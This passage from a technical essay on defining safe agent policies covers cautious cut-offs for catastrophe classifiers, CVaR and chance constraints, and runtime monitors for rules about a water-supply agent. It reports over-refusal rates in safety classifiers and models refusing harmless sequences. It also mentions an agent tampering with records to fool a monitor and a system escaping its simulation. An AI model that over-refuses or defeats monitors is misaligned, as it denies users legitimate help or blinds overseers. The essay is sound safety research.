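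His remedies include rewarding contractors for the most egregious examples and counting only injuries that the text describes vividly. The second is nearly the opposite of the cautious rule. His reason is that a weak classifier can miss an implied injury because it does not understand the sentence, whereas the catastrophes that most worry Redwood require skill, such as breaking into a data centre and feeding its operators false data. A narrow definition seems better for that kind of danger, but it would not suit the water supply, where an agent could do great harm through incompetence.

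### What cautious cut-offs cost in newer classifiers

AI companies now run classifiers of this kind on real conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that stops Anthropic's Claude models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. The prototype, which prioritised robustness, would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, a rate the paper calls impractical. An improved version with the same coverage refused about 1.74%, and one that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a later system that lowered the rate to 0.05%.

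Most of this improvement came from better classifiers and training data, and some came from changing what happens after a doubtful verdict. Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs little computing in front of a more accurate one. The first classifier can flag exchanges very readily, because the system sends flagged exchanges to the second classifier instead of refusing them. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to this second check. A doubtful verdict from the first classifier therefore led to some extra computing, which few users noticed.

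An average over all traffic doesn't show what happens near the line, though. The chemical-weapons classifiers barely affected most people, but Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the rise in false alarms was more noticeable for harmless questions about chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues chose cut-offs that caught as many attacks as possible while keeping false alarms under fixed limits, such as an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points in refusals on one set of ordinary conversations. Redwood set its cut-off as low as story quality allowed, and *Trial without Error* recommended raising the cut-off until the agent could learn. All of these projects based the cut-off on how much loss of usefulness was acceptable, not on a view about where catastrophe begins.

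Caution helps much less when the judge is weak. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) reports a test of a keyword filter at three levels of strictness on 60 prompts, and its published rates imply that 30 were harmful and 30 harmless. The loosest setting caught 13 harmful prompts and blocked 1 harmless one. The middle setting caught 18 and blocked 2, and the strictest caught 22 and blocked 13. Moving from the middle setting to the strictest therefore stopped 4 more harmful prompts but also blocked 11 more harmless ones, and 8 harmful prompts still got through. The sample is tiny, but one would expect this pattern from a judge that cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in hard cases.

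It is also hard to say how many of a cautious rule's extra alarms are really errors, because labellers differ on what counts as harmful. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) presents a classifier that labels content safe, unsafe or "controversial", meaning that its harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. Strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The team measured both modes by F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The largest model scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode on a benchmark called ToxicChat, but 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on another, Aegis. Whether the cautious rule improved the classifier therefore depended on which labellers' standards were used. On HarmBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, the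 two modes differed by only 1.5 points.

The rule can also make a judge look better than it is, since a judge who answered "unsure" to everything would be credited with catching every catastrophe. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested several Claude models on screening biological sequences for hazards, and sometimes a model refused to engage with the sequence. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% and 37.6%. Counting refusals as hazard calls, instead of leaving them out, changed the measured detection rate by an order of magnitude. The refusals carry information, since they were more common for toxins, but they don't establish that the model assessed the sequence.

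### When harmless options run out

Redwood's system could reject a quarter of all harmless texts and still produce a usable continuation, because there is nearly always another way to continue a story. It could sample as many as 100 sentences, and readers saw only the one that passed. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the system's reliability to these alternatives and say that the same may not be true for other tasks.

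For about thirty prompts, the classifiers rejected every sentence that the generator proposed, although they rejected only 50% to 60% overall. If each rejection were independent, the chance of 100 in a row would be below 10⁻²², and no story would ever run out of options. But the doubt came from the situation in the prompt, so it applied to every continuation. Many of these stories were already about death or injury, such as one that broke off at "He died in my arms", but one prompt was a definition of an irregular heartbeat and another was a recipe for a potion. For these prompts the system output nothing, which the team scored as a loss, but they were rare enough to leave the average almost unchanged.

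Doing nothing isn't always safe for an agent in charge of a water supply. If it finds contamination near an old main, closing the main, flushing it and leaving it open may all lead to histories that a cautious judge would mark as catastrophes. The Alignment Research Center notes that blocking a model's output in a high-stakes situation could be catastrophic if there is no safe action to fall back on. One version of the Blocker in *Trial without Error* never blocks the action with the lowest score, so the agent always has at least one move. However, the judge may still call that action a catastrophe.

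Counting "unsure" as yes can also favour the more dangerous policy. Of the three policies for the town's water, only R ever poisons anybody. A judge might be sure that mass poisoning is a catastrophe and that clean running is not, but unsure about both kinds of outage. The cautious rule then puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% under P, 3% under Q and 0.5% under R. With a risk limit of 1%, only R counts as safe.

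## Graded scores with limits on the average, the chance or the tail

Policy R passes the cautious test because a short outage and a mass poisoning count the same under a binary verdict. The designer can instead keep the judge's score, a number between 0 and 1 for every history. A policy then produces a distribution of scores, and the designer can limit some feature of it, such as its average or its tail.

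In the water example, the average of the three judges' scores is 0 for clean running, 0.3 for the short outage, 0.6 for the long outage with illness and 1 for mass poisoning. (Averaging is only one way to combine the judges.)

### Three limits on one score

Write S(h) for the score of history h. An expectation constraint limits the average score over all the histories a policy may produce:

E[S] = Σ P(h | π, μ) · S(h) ≤ d

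Here d is the limit. Most work on safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error under safety limits, uses this constraint. In that work, S is the total of the small costs the agent incurs step by step.

A chance constraint limits the probability that the score reaches a cut-off c:

P(S ≥ c) ≤ δ

The cut-off turns the score back into a yes-or-no verdict, so this is the original definition of a safe policy with an explicit threshold. People in finance express much the same limit using value at risk (VaR), the lowest score that at most a fraction δ of histories exceed.

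The third option limits the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average score over the worst fraction α of histories:

CVaR_α(S) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, for u from 1 − α to 1

Here q(u) is the score that a fraction u of histories do not exceed. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, gave a method that finds the VaR and optimises the CVaR in one calculation. It rests on this formula:

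CVaR_α(S) = min over η of { η + (1/α) · E[max(0, S − η)] }

The formula adds the threshold η to 1/α times the average amount by which scores exceed it. Raising the threshold slightly lowers the total as long as more than a fraction α of histories still exceed it, so the minimum falls at the VaR. For policy Q and the worst 1%, a threshold of 0 gives 100 × 0.03 × 0.6 = 1.8, a threshold of 0.3 gives 0.3 + 100 × 0.03 × 0.3 = 1.2, and a threshold of 0.6 gives 0.6, which is the CVaR. A designer can search over policies and thresholds together, without first working out which histories belong to the tail.

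| Measure | Policy P | Policy Q | Policy R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0.03 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Chance of a score of 0.5 or more | 0 | 3% | 0.5% |
| Average over the worst 1% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

R is the safest policy on average, and P is the safest by the chance of a high score. By CVaR, P is safest for tails smaller than about 1.7% and R is safest for larger ones. Designers with the same scores and probabilities can therefore accept different policies. One who limits the average to 0.01 would accept only R, one who allows a 1% chance of reaching 0.5 would accept P and R, and one who limits the average over the worst 1% to 0.4 would accept only P.

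If the average score over the worst 1% of histories is below the cut-off, then fewer than 1% of histories reach the cut-off. Otherwise, every history in the worst 1% would reach it, and so would their average. The reverse does not hold, because Policy R reaches the cut-off of 0.4 in only 0.5% of histories but averages 0.5 over its worst 1%.

A limit on the average constrains the tail much less tightly. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) compares the two guarantees for costs that are never negative. Leaving estimation error aside, an average of at most β guarantees only that the worst fraction ε averages at most β/ε. With an average limit of 0.01 and a tail of 1%, that bound is 1, the top of the scale, so a policy with a 1% chance of mass poisoning would pass.

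### What the numbers have to mean

The expectation constraint treats a 10% chance of a short outage, scored 0.3, and a 3% chance of a mass poisoning, scored 1, as equally bad. This is right if the scores are probabilities, because the average score is then the overall probability of a catastrophe. If the scores measure severity, it is right only if the judge chose them so that three and a third short outages are as bad as one poisoning. If the judge only meant to rank the histories, the average has no clear meaning.

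If the judge squares every score, the ranking of the histories stays the same, but the short outage now scores 0.09 and the long one 0.36.

| Measure, with squared scores | Policy P | Policy Q | Policy R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 0.009 | 0.0108 | 0.005 |
| Chance of reaching the squared cut-off, 0.25 | 0 | 3% | 0.5% |
| Average over the worst 1% | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.5 |

P now has a lower average than Q, and R has replaced Q as the policy with the worst tail. Only the chances are unchanged. A chance constraint only requires the judge to rank outcomes and choose a cutoff, which is an advantage when nobody can say what a score of 0.6 means.

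However, a chance constraint doesn't measure how far a history goes past the cut-off. An agent that is sure to reach 0.5 anyway has no reason under it to prefer a long outage to a mass poisoning. The constraint also encourages an optimiser to settle just below the cut-off. CVaR falls between the average and the chance constraint because it uses the order of the scores to pick out the worst histories, but averaging them requires scores that can be added.

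### Pooled risks and doubtful probabilities

Financial mathematicians call a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions: raising scores never lowers the risk, adding a fixed amount to every score adds that amount to the risk, doubling every score doubles the risk, and the risk of two things together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. VaR fails the last condition. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, describe CVaR as coherent and as able to quantify dangers beyond VaR.

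Suppose two independent agents each run half the town's supply, and each has a 0.8% chance of causing a mass poisoning but otherwise does no harm. Fewer than 1% of each agent's histories score above 0, so each has a VaR of 0 at the 1% level. Together they cause a poisoning in about 1.6% of years, so the VaR of their combined harm is 1. Two agents that each pass a 1% limit make a town that fails it. The average over the worst 1% is 0.8 for each agent and about 1.0 for the two together, safely below the sum of 1.6. (The designer could still add the two probabilities and get a correct bound of 1.6%. It is the separate passes that don't combine.)

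CVaR can also be read as a worst case over probabilities. For histories with probabilities P(h),

CVaR_α(S) = max over P′ of E′[S], where P′(h) ≤ P(h)/α for every h

and E′ is the average under the alternative probabilities P′. For the worst 1%, imagine an adversary who may make any history up to 100 times as likely, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. Under policy R the adversary can raise mass poisoning from 0.5% to 50%, which gives 0.5. Under policy Q, the long outage starts at 3%, so the adversary can make it certain and get 0.6.

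A CVaR limit therefore gives some protection if the designer has underestimated how often things go wrong, but not against a history the designer thought impossible, because multiplying a probability of zero by 100 still gives zero. It also doesn't protect against a judge who scores the histories wrongly. That would require taking a worst case over judges.

### A plan the agent later abandons

Unlike the average, CVaR can rank courses of action inconsistently over time. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes how a decision-maker can rate one course of action as riskier than another today, yet less risky tomorrow, whatever happens in between.

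Suppose the water agent has a 10% chance of finding contamination in an old main this year, and nothing else can go wrong. It can close the main, which causes a long outage scored 0.6, or flush it, which has a 20% chance of causing a mass poisoning and otherwise causes a short outage. The designer requires the average score over the worst 10% of years to be at most 0.5.

In January, the worst 10% of years are exactly the years with contamination. Flushing would average 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 in those years and closing would average 0.6, so the plan to flush passes and the plan to close fails. In June, the agent finds contamination and recalculates from there. The worst 10% of the possible outcomes of flushing are now all mass poisonings, which score 1. Closing therefore looks better, and the agent ends up following the plan that failed in January.

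An agent that minimised the average score would flush in both months. According to *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021), the property that lets one split such a problem into stages holds only for averages and maximum-type measures.

One fix is to measure risk only at the start and hold the agent to the plan it makes then. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021) explains this as a change in the tail level. In an example like the one above, suppose the agent starts by considering only the worst 10% of outcomes. Once it is in the bad branch, it should give all the remaining outcomes their ordinary weight, because they all fall within that 10%.

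Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives a practical way to do this. For a fixed threshold η, the agent only has to minimise the average overshoot, which is an ordinary expectation, but it must remember how much of the threshold it has used so far. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) credits Bäuerle and Ott with the idea, in 2011, of adding the accumulated past cost to the agent's description of its situation, so that the search no longer has to cover every rule that depends on the full history. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies this idea by subtracting each step's reward from a running budget and solving the problem backwards from the last step.

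*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) warns that tracking the changing tail level instead of the budget works only for evaluating a fixed policy and fails when searching for the best one. A running budget requires a score that is a sum over steps. A judge who scores whole histories may not provide such a score, and the agent would then have to keep track of the entire history. The formal definition allows this, but it makes the computation much harder.

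The other repair is to nest the measure, applying CVaR at each step to the CVaR of what comes next. In June, flushing has a nested risk of 1 and closing has 0.6, so the agent plans from January to close the main and keeps to that plan. But nested values depend on when the uncertainty resolves. As of January, flushing has a 2% chance of leading to a mass poisoning, an 8% chance of a short outage and a 90% chance of clean running. If the agent learned the outcome all at once, the nested risk of flushing would be 0.44. Because it learns of the contamination first and the result of flushing later, the nested risk is 1. A judge who reads the finished record would give the histories the same scores in both cases.

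*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) takes a third, less demanding approach. It starts with a policy that no other policy uniformly beats and constructs step-by-step risk measures under which that policy is time-consistent. If one can usually find such a measure for a reasonable policy, then time consistency alone is a weak reason for choosing one policy over another.

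For a definition of safety, holding the agent to the original plan seems the better fix, because it leaves the definition as the designer wrote it. But in June the town's engineers would have to accept a 20% chance of a mass poisoning because of a calculation made in January, and they would probably want to override the plan.

### Putting a price on the score

Engineers usually enforce a limit during training by turning it into a price. They give the agent the objective

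J(π) − λ · (E[S] − d)

where J(π) is the expected reward and the price λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. After each round of training they adjust the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (E[S] − d))

The price rises while the average score is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the limit is 0.01, the step size is 100, and policy Q earns 0.05 more reward than R. While the agent follows Q, which has an average score of 0.018, the penalty per unit of harm rises by 0.8 per round and reaches 4 after five rounds. The penalty for Q's extra harm of 0.013 is then 0.052, which is more than its extra reward, so the agent switches to R. The penalty per unit now falls by 0.5 per round until Q's extra reward outweighs the penalty for its extra harm again. In the long run the agent spends about 38% of rounds on Q and 62% on R, and the average score over all rounds is exactly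 0.01, so the mixture meets the limit even though Q alone would break it.

Designers can use the same method for a tail limit. Keswani and colleagues, for instance, adjust the penalty according to the CVaR of recent training episodes. But the method cannot distinguish between two policies with the same value of whatever it measures. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) make this point about averages in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*. They add that with neural networks, the method doesn't guarantee that even the average stays within its limit.

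*Online Learning 2* describes a model, due to the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, in which the price is fixed from the start. It is a bandit problem: a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and finds out only how that option did. Each option is a way of responding to situations, and it brings both a reward and a graded catastrophic risk. The learner tries to maximise

reward − risk / τ

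where τ is the risk tolerance, a very small number. If τ is 0.001, an extra risk of 0.001 cancels a whole unit of reward. The model assumes that at least one option carries no risk. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that option is worth at least 0, so the best option can't have an average risk above τ, or its payoff would be negative. The trade-off therefore implies an expectation constraint.

Learning is slow under such a payoff because its range is about 1/τ, and the number of trials that a standard method needs grows with the square of the range. Dangerous situations rarely come up in ordinary use, so Taylor's learner also practises on situations drawn from a guess about where each option is dangerous. The guess may understate the share of any dangerous situation by at most a known factor a. The learner also caps the penalty for risk. The number of trials then depends on a instead of 1/τ.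 For a tolerance of 0.001 and a factor of 10, the squared term falls from a million to a hundred.

*Online Learning 2* assumes a guess with a grain of truth for every option and every situation, and acknowledges that this may be very hard to find. It also assumes that the learner can cause catastrophes harmlessly while it explores, in a simulation or under human review, and acknowledges that this fails if the system can escape the simulation. In the later model by Plaut and colleagues, the learner can instead ask a mentor a limited number of questions.

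### Policies that pass on average and fail in the tail

Tetteh and Fleming tested how much a policy's average and tail results can differ in practice. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks in which an agent incurs a cost for each unsafe step, such as entering a hazard. The limit was a cost of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes, averaged the cost of the ten worst, and called the policy tail-safe if that average was also within 25. This test is stricter than a limit on the overall average. For example, a policy with a cost of zero in 90 episodes and 100 in each of the other ten has an overall average of 10, well within the limit, but a tail average of 100.

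They first evaluated five standard algorithms, all designed to limit the average, on three navigation tasks. The tail averages were between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. However, most of these policies also broke the limit on the average, so they don't show much about the difference between the two limits. The clearest cases are the policies that met it:

| Algorithm and task | Average cost | Average of the worst 10% | Reward |
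| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO, PointGoal1 | 19 | 139 | 2.9 |
| OQ-SAC, PointPush1 | 20 | 204 | −0.1 |
| SAC-Lagrangian, PointPush1 | 8 | 76 | 0.0 |

Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, penalises the tail directly. The last two policies earned almost nothing, so an agent can fail at its task, stay within the average limit and still have terrible results in its worst runs.

Limiting the tail directly did not solve the problem. On PointGoal1, the researchers compared 17 policies from four families of stricter or tail-aware methods, including an unconstrained reference. As the penalties grew, the reward fell towards zero, but the tail average stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, the tail average stayed between 200 and 420.

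The results were very different in simulated walking and running tasks, where the agent incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC kept the tail of the cost within its limit in every training run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. On the two tasks where the researchers tested the method with parts removed or changed, a version that penalised only the average cost did just as well.

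Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, a running task, 100% of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe, and the typical one earned a high reward. On PointButton1, only 7% were safe. They describe the link as an association because the tasks where some method succeeded all involved locomotion, while the failures all involved navigation. A tail limit can therefore be the right requirement for safety even if no available policy meets it.

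The "worst 10%" here is also not rare. A designer worried about one bad year in a thousand would need far more than 100 test episodes.

### Rare failures give little to learn from

Stricter limits are harder to train for because violations become rarer. If a policy breaks a limit once in 10,000 runs, about nine in ten batches of 1,000 runs contain no violation, and training on such a batch cannot reduce the chance of a violation. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the relative error of an estimate grows without bound as violations become rare, whether the method counts violations or averages the tail.

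Their own method, Canary, uses the average m and variance s² of all the scores instead. By Cantelli's inequality, if the average is below the cut-off c,

P(S ≥ c) ≤ s² / (s² + (c − m)²)

whatever the shape of the distribution. Canary keeps the right-hand side within the risk limit. The researchers trained it and several other methods with a 2% limit in three simulated environments, 30 times in each.

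| Method | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canary | 0.2% (100% of runs) | 1.1% (87%) | 1.6% (87%) |
| CPO, counting violations | 3.0% (0%) | 6.0% (0%) | 4.1% (7%) |
| CVaR-CPO, limiting the tail average | 3.8% (0%) | 1.5% (87%) | 2.0% (53%) |

The first figure is the chance of breaking the cost limit, averaged over the second half of training. The figure in brackets is the share of training runs that kept this chance within 2%. Canary did best or tied for best everywhere, but its reward was low. In PointGoal its reward was 4.0, compared with 12.1 for CPO and 69.0 for an agent with no limit.

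Much of that loss comes from Cantelli's inequality, which must hold for every distribution with the same average and variance. In the water example, policy P has an average of 0.03 and a variance of 0.0081. With a cut-off of 0.5, the inequality bounds P's chance of reaching it at 3.5%, though the true chance is zero. For R, the bound is 2.0% and the true chance is 0.5%. With a risk limit of 1%, using the bound would rule out P, Q and R.

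Assuming that the distribution has a familiar shape is worse. At the averages and variances that Canary reached in EcoAnt, a bell curve would underestimate the chance of a violation by a factor of about two million.

Canary's stability also depends on most runs having some cost. That holds for a robot that uses battery power at every step, but it would often fail for a catastrophe judge, who gives nearly every history a zero. Policy R scores above zero in only 0.5% of histories, so its average and variance are as hard to estimate as the chance of a poisoning.

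Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, met the same difficulty with real robots. They wanted to limit the chance that a run ever leaves a safe set, but a yes-or-no result for the whole run tended to stall learning. So they trained on a penalty that builds up step by step. In a run of n steps with risk limit δ, each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/n to the penalty and each safe step subtracts δ/n. Keeping the expected total at zero or less limits the expected number of unsafe steps to δ, which is the condition in Paternain and colleagues' theorem. The version Mestres and colleagues used also discourages the robot from going near the edge of the safe set.

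This condition is stricter than the original one because it counts every unsafe step. A 1% chance of falling over and lying there for 100 steps counts as one expected unsafe step, which is 100 times a limit of 1%. Even so, a humanoid robot learned to walk with far fewer violations than under standard training and with comparable final reward, and a small drone learned to dodge approaching obstacles. In a squatting task, adding an ordinary penalty to the reward did about as well, but only with the right weight, which nobody knew beforehand. Mestres and colleagues say that the experiments did not meet all the conditions of their safety theorems.

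After training, there is a better way to measure a small chance of a harmful answer than waiting for failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to create an unsafe version of a language model by altering its internal activity. Answers are sampled from that version, where harmful ones appear often enough to be counted, and each is reweighted by how likely the original model was to give it. Like Taylor's learner, the method samples where catastrophes are common and corrects for doing so. It still needs a judge to decide which answers are harmful.

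### Comparing whole distributions

A designer might try to avoid choosing among the average, the chance and the tail by using first-order stochastic dominance. By this criterion, one policy is at least as safe as another if, for every level of harm, its chance of exceeding that level is no higher. Its average harm is then also no higher, nor is its CVaR at any tail level. Like a chance constraint, dominance requires only that the judge rank the histories.

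Often, neither of two policies dominates the other. R exceeds a score of 0.2 less often than P does (0.5% against 10%), but R sometimes exceeds 0.7 and P never does. The same kind of conflict arises in the other two pairs, so none of the three water policies dominates another. This is why the choice of measure could change their order.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply dominance to language models. An existing method, Safe RLHF, trains one model of how helpful people find an answer and another of how harmful they find it, then maximises helpfulness with a limit on average harm. Chittepu and colleagues replace that limit with a comparison between the new model's harm scores and those of the model before this training. They line up the two distributions from least to most harmful and add up the gaps wherever the new model is better:

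∫ max(0, q_old(u) − q_new(u)) du ≥ κ

They also try versions that give more weight to gaps among the most harmful answers, including one with the weights of CVaR.

This constraint is weaker than dominance. It counts improvements but doesn't subtract places where the new model is worse, so a model could meet it with a large gain among mild answers despite a loss among the worst ones. The guarantee of a lower average or tail holds in full only if there are no such losses, which the researchers say is typical by the end of training.

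They tested it on a language model with three billion parameters. According to the harm model, 55% of answers were safe before this training and 93% after Safe RLHF. The version with CVaR weights reached 97%, compared with 92% for equal weights and 88% for a version based on VaR, so the improvement seems to come more from emphasising the tail than from comparing whole distributions. The CVaR version had a lower harm score than Safe RLHF in the tail but a higher one on average, so the conflict between the two measures appears in language models too.

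The harm model that graded these answers was also used in training. In a separate test on HarmBench, another language model compared pairs of answers. It rated the CVaR version's answer better in 28.6% of cases, Safe RLHF's better in 24.9%, and the rest as ties. The advantage is small and varied by several points between training runs.

With CVaR, somebody still has to choose the size of the tail. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that one size can suit every use, and they train a single model whose tail size the user can set. For comparison, they also trained separate small models, each with a fixed tail size, and scored each model at several other sizes. On film reviews, where the aim was positive sentiment, the model trained on the worst 10% of answers scored 0.66 over the worst 20%, and the model trained on the worst 90% scored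 0.29. Over the worst 80%, the first model scored 0.79 and the second 0.89. Scores varied by about 0.25 between runs.

On the safety task, the stricter model scored higher at both levels, averaging 8.48 against 5.57 over the worst 20% of answers and 9.14 against 8.74 over the worst 80%. Focusing on the worst answers did not lower the broader average on this task, whereas a designer in the water example has to choose between better worst cases and a better average.

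## Letting the judge abstain

Graded scoring requires a number, and a judge may not honestly be able to choose one for nine hours without water and forty illnesses. One alternative is to let the judge answer "undetermined". Redwood's labellers could answer "Unsure", but the team changed every "Unsure" to "Yes" before training. If "undetermined" answers are kept, the definition of a safe policy has to cover histories labelled neither yes nor no.

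### Blanks and third verdicts

There are two ways to describe such a judge mathematically. A partial predicate gives a yes or a no for some histories and no value for the rest. A three-valued predicate gives every history a value of yes, no or undetermined. Replacing the missing values with "undetermined" turns a partial predicate into a three-valued one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* traces the logician Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic to his 1938 work on partiality in computation, where values can also be missing. For example, a program that runs forever on some input never returns a value.

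The original definition of a safe policy requires the histories with a "yes" to have a total probability of at most δ. It could instead have required the histories with a "no" to have a total probability of at least 1 − δ. The two versions are equivalent if the judge always answers, but they can differ if the judge abstains. Suppose δ is 1% and the judge abstains on the short outage, which policy P causes in 10% of years. P passes the first version because no history has a "yes", but fails the second because the histories with a "no" have a total probability of only 90%, below the required 99%.

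It also matters why the judge abstains. The history may be unfinished, a problem computer scientists have studied. In June, for example, nobody can tell whether the year will include a mass poisoning, but the question will have an answer by the end of December. The case may instead be borderline, a problem philosophers have studied. Forty mild illnesses may still be a borderline catastrophe when the year is over and all the facts are known.

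### Unfinished histories

Runtime verification means checking a system against a written rule while the system runs. A program called a monitor reads the system's events one by one and reports whether the system has kept the rule. Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. An LTL rule is true or false of an infinite sequence of events, but at any point a monitor has read only a finite beginning of that sequence, called a prefix.

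Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, set out a three-valued version called LTL3. For a prefix u and a rule φ, the verdict is

- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- inconclusive, otherwise.

A prefix is good if its verdict is "true" and bad if its verdict is "false". With only two verdicts, a monitor would have to report a rule as kept or broken before the events had determined which.

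Suppose the designer counts it as catastrophic to reopen a contaminated main before a laboratory test has come back clean. The rule is "the main is not reopened until there is a clean test", or

¬reopen U clean

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The monitor needs three states, and starts in "waiting".

| Current state | Verdict | If neither event happens | If a test is clean | If the main reopens without a clean test |
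| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | Undetermined | Waiting | Kept | Broken |
| Kept | True | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Broken | False | Broken | Broken | Broken |

If the agent closes the main on Monday and the first clean test arrives on Thursday, the monitor reports "undetermined" for three days and then "true". If the agent reopens the main on Wednesday, the monitor reports "false" from then on, even if Thursday's test is clean. Reopening the main in the same step as the first clean test satisfies the rule, because "until" covers only the steps before the test. Bauer and colleagues built a monitor of the same form for a common fault in C++ programs, where a thread starts before the program has finished initialising.

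The monitor never leaves "kept" or "broken", and this is true of definite verdicts in general. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof. If every continuation of Monday to Thursday keeps the rule, then so does every continuation of Monday to Friday, because each of these is also a continuation of Monday to Thursday. A judge of this kind never has to withdraw a "yes" or a "no". (The verdict is only as good as the record, though. If the agent has tampered with the laboratory results, a permanent verdict is permanently wrong.)

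The monitor also reports a good or bad prefix as early as the rule allows. The classical version treats every sequence of events as possible, so it would wait for a poisoning even if the chlorine had run out and nothing could prevent one. Bollig's monitors can use a model of the system and consider only the continuations it allows. They may also observe only some of the events, in which case a verdict is definite only if it is the same for every course of events that fits the observations. If a cracked pipe gives the same readings as a sound one, the monitor can never report the crack, even after the year is over.

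In LTL, "until" requires the clean test to arrive eventually, so an agent that keeps the main closed forever and never gets a clean test breaks the rule about the main. A designer who finds this behaviour acceptable could add "or the main stays closed forever" to the rule. Both rules have the same monitor, which reports "undetermined" forever in this case, even though the agent breaks the old rule and satisfies the new one.

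### Rules that never get a verdict

For some rules, a judge can never reach a verdict, however long it watches the agent. One example is "every complaint about the water eventually gets an answer". The agent may still answer any complaint that is open today, and it may ignore the next one, so every prefix can continue in a way that keeps the rule and in a way that breaks it. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, cites an earlier finding by Bauer and colleagues that 43 of 97 formulas from a standard collection of software specifications always get an inconclusive verdict.

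Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if neither it nor any finite continuation of it is good or bad. Monitoring can stop at an ugly prefix because the verdict will never change. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a formula that may or may not lead to one. A water-supply version is "the agent replaces the old main in the second month, or it never stops inspecting it". If the agent replaces the main in the second month, it has kept the rule. Otherwise it must keep inspecting forever, and no finite record can show whether it will.

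A rule is monitorable, in Bauer and colleagues' sense, if it has no ugly prefixes, which means that a verdict always remains possible. Monitorable rules include every rule whose violations always show up in a finite prefix, such as "nobody is ever poisoned", every rule whose fulfilment always does, such as "the agent replaces the old main at some point", and some rules of neither kind. But a monitorable rule may never receive a verdict. A monitor for "nobody is ever poisoned" reports a poisoning as soon as one happens, and otherwise reports "undetermined" for as long as the system runs. If the designer counted "undetermined" as a catastrophe, every policy with an unlimited lifetime would be certain to cause one. A designer who wants to treat doubt cautiously therefore needs to set an end date.

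*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses four verdicts for histories that end: permanently broken, permanently kept, temporarily broken and temporarily kept. The complaint rule is temporarily broken while a complaint is open and temporarily kept when none is. These verdicts come from a system that Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed for endless histories in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, which calls the temporary ones "possibly false" and "possibly true". The temporary verdicts carry more information than "undetermined", but they can change with each new event. When the history ends, whichever verdict holds becomes final, so a complaint that arrives on the last evening of December would break the rule. A rule with a deadline, such as "every complaint gets an answer within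 30 days", avoids most of this problem, because a monitor can report a violation on the thirty-first day.

Fischer's own method gives a yes-or-no verdict and a level of confidence at every step. It assumes the system has finitely many states and moves between them with fixed but unknown probabilities, none below a known minimum. The monitor finds the model of the system that makes the observed events most likely. This model contains only the states and moves seen so far. The rule holds in it with a probability of either 0 or 1, which gives the verdict. The confidence comes from comparing how well this model explains the events with how well the best models that give the opposite verdict explain them.

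Suppose the water agent has been in the same state 500 times and answered the complaint each time. If it could also ignore a complaint from that state, and every possible move has a probability of at least 1%, the chance of never having seen it do so is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Fischer proves that the verdict is eventually correct and that the confidence then grows without bound. But the assumptions are hard to accept for catastrophes, because a catastrophic move may have a probability of one in a billion, and an agent's probabilities change as it learns.

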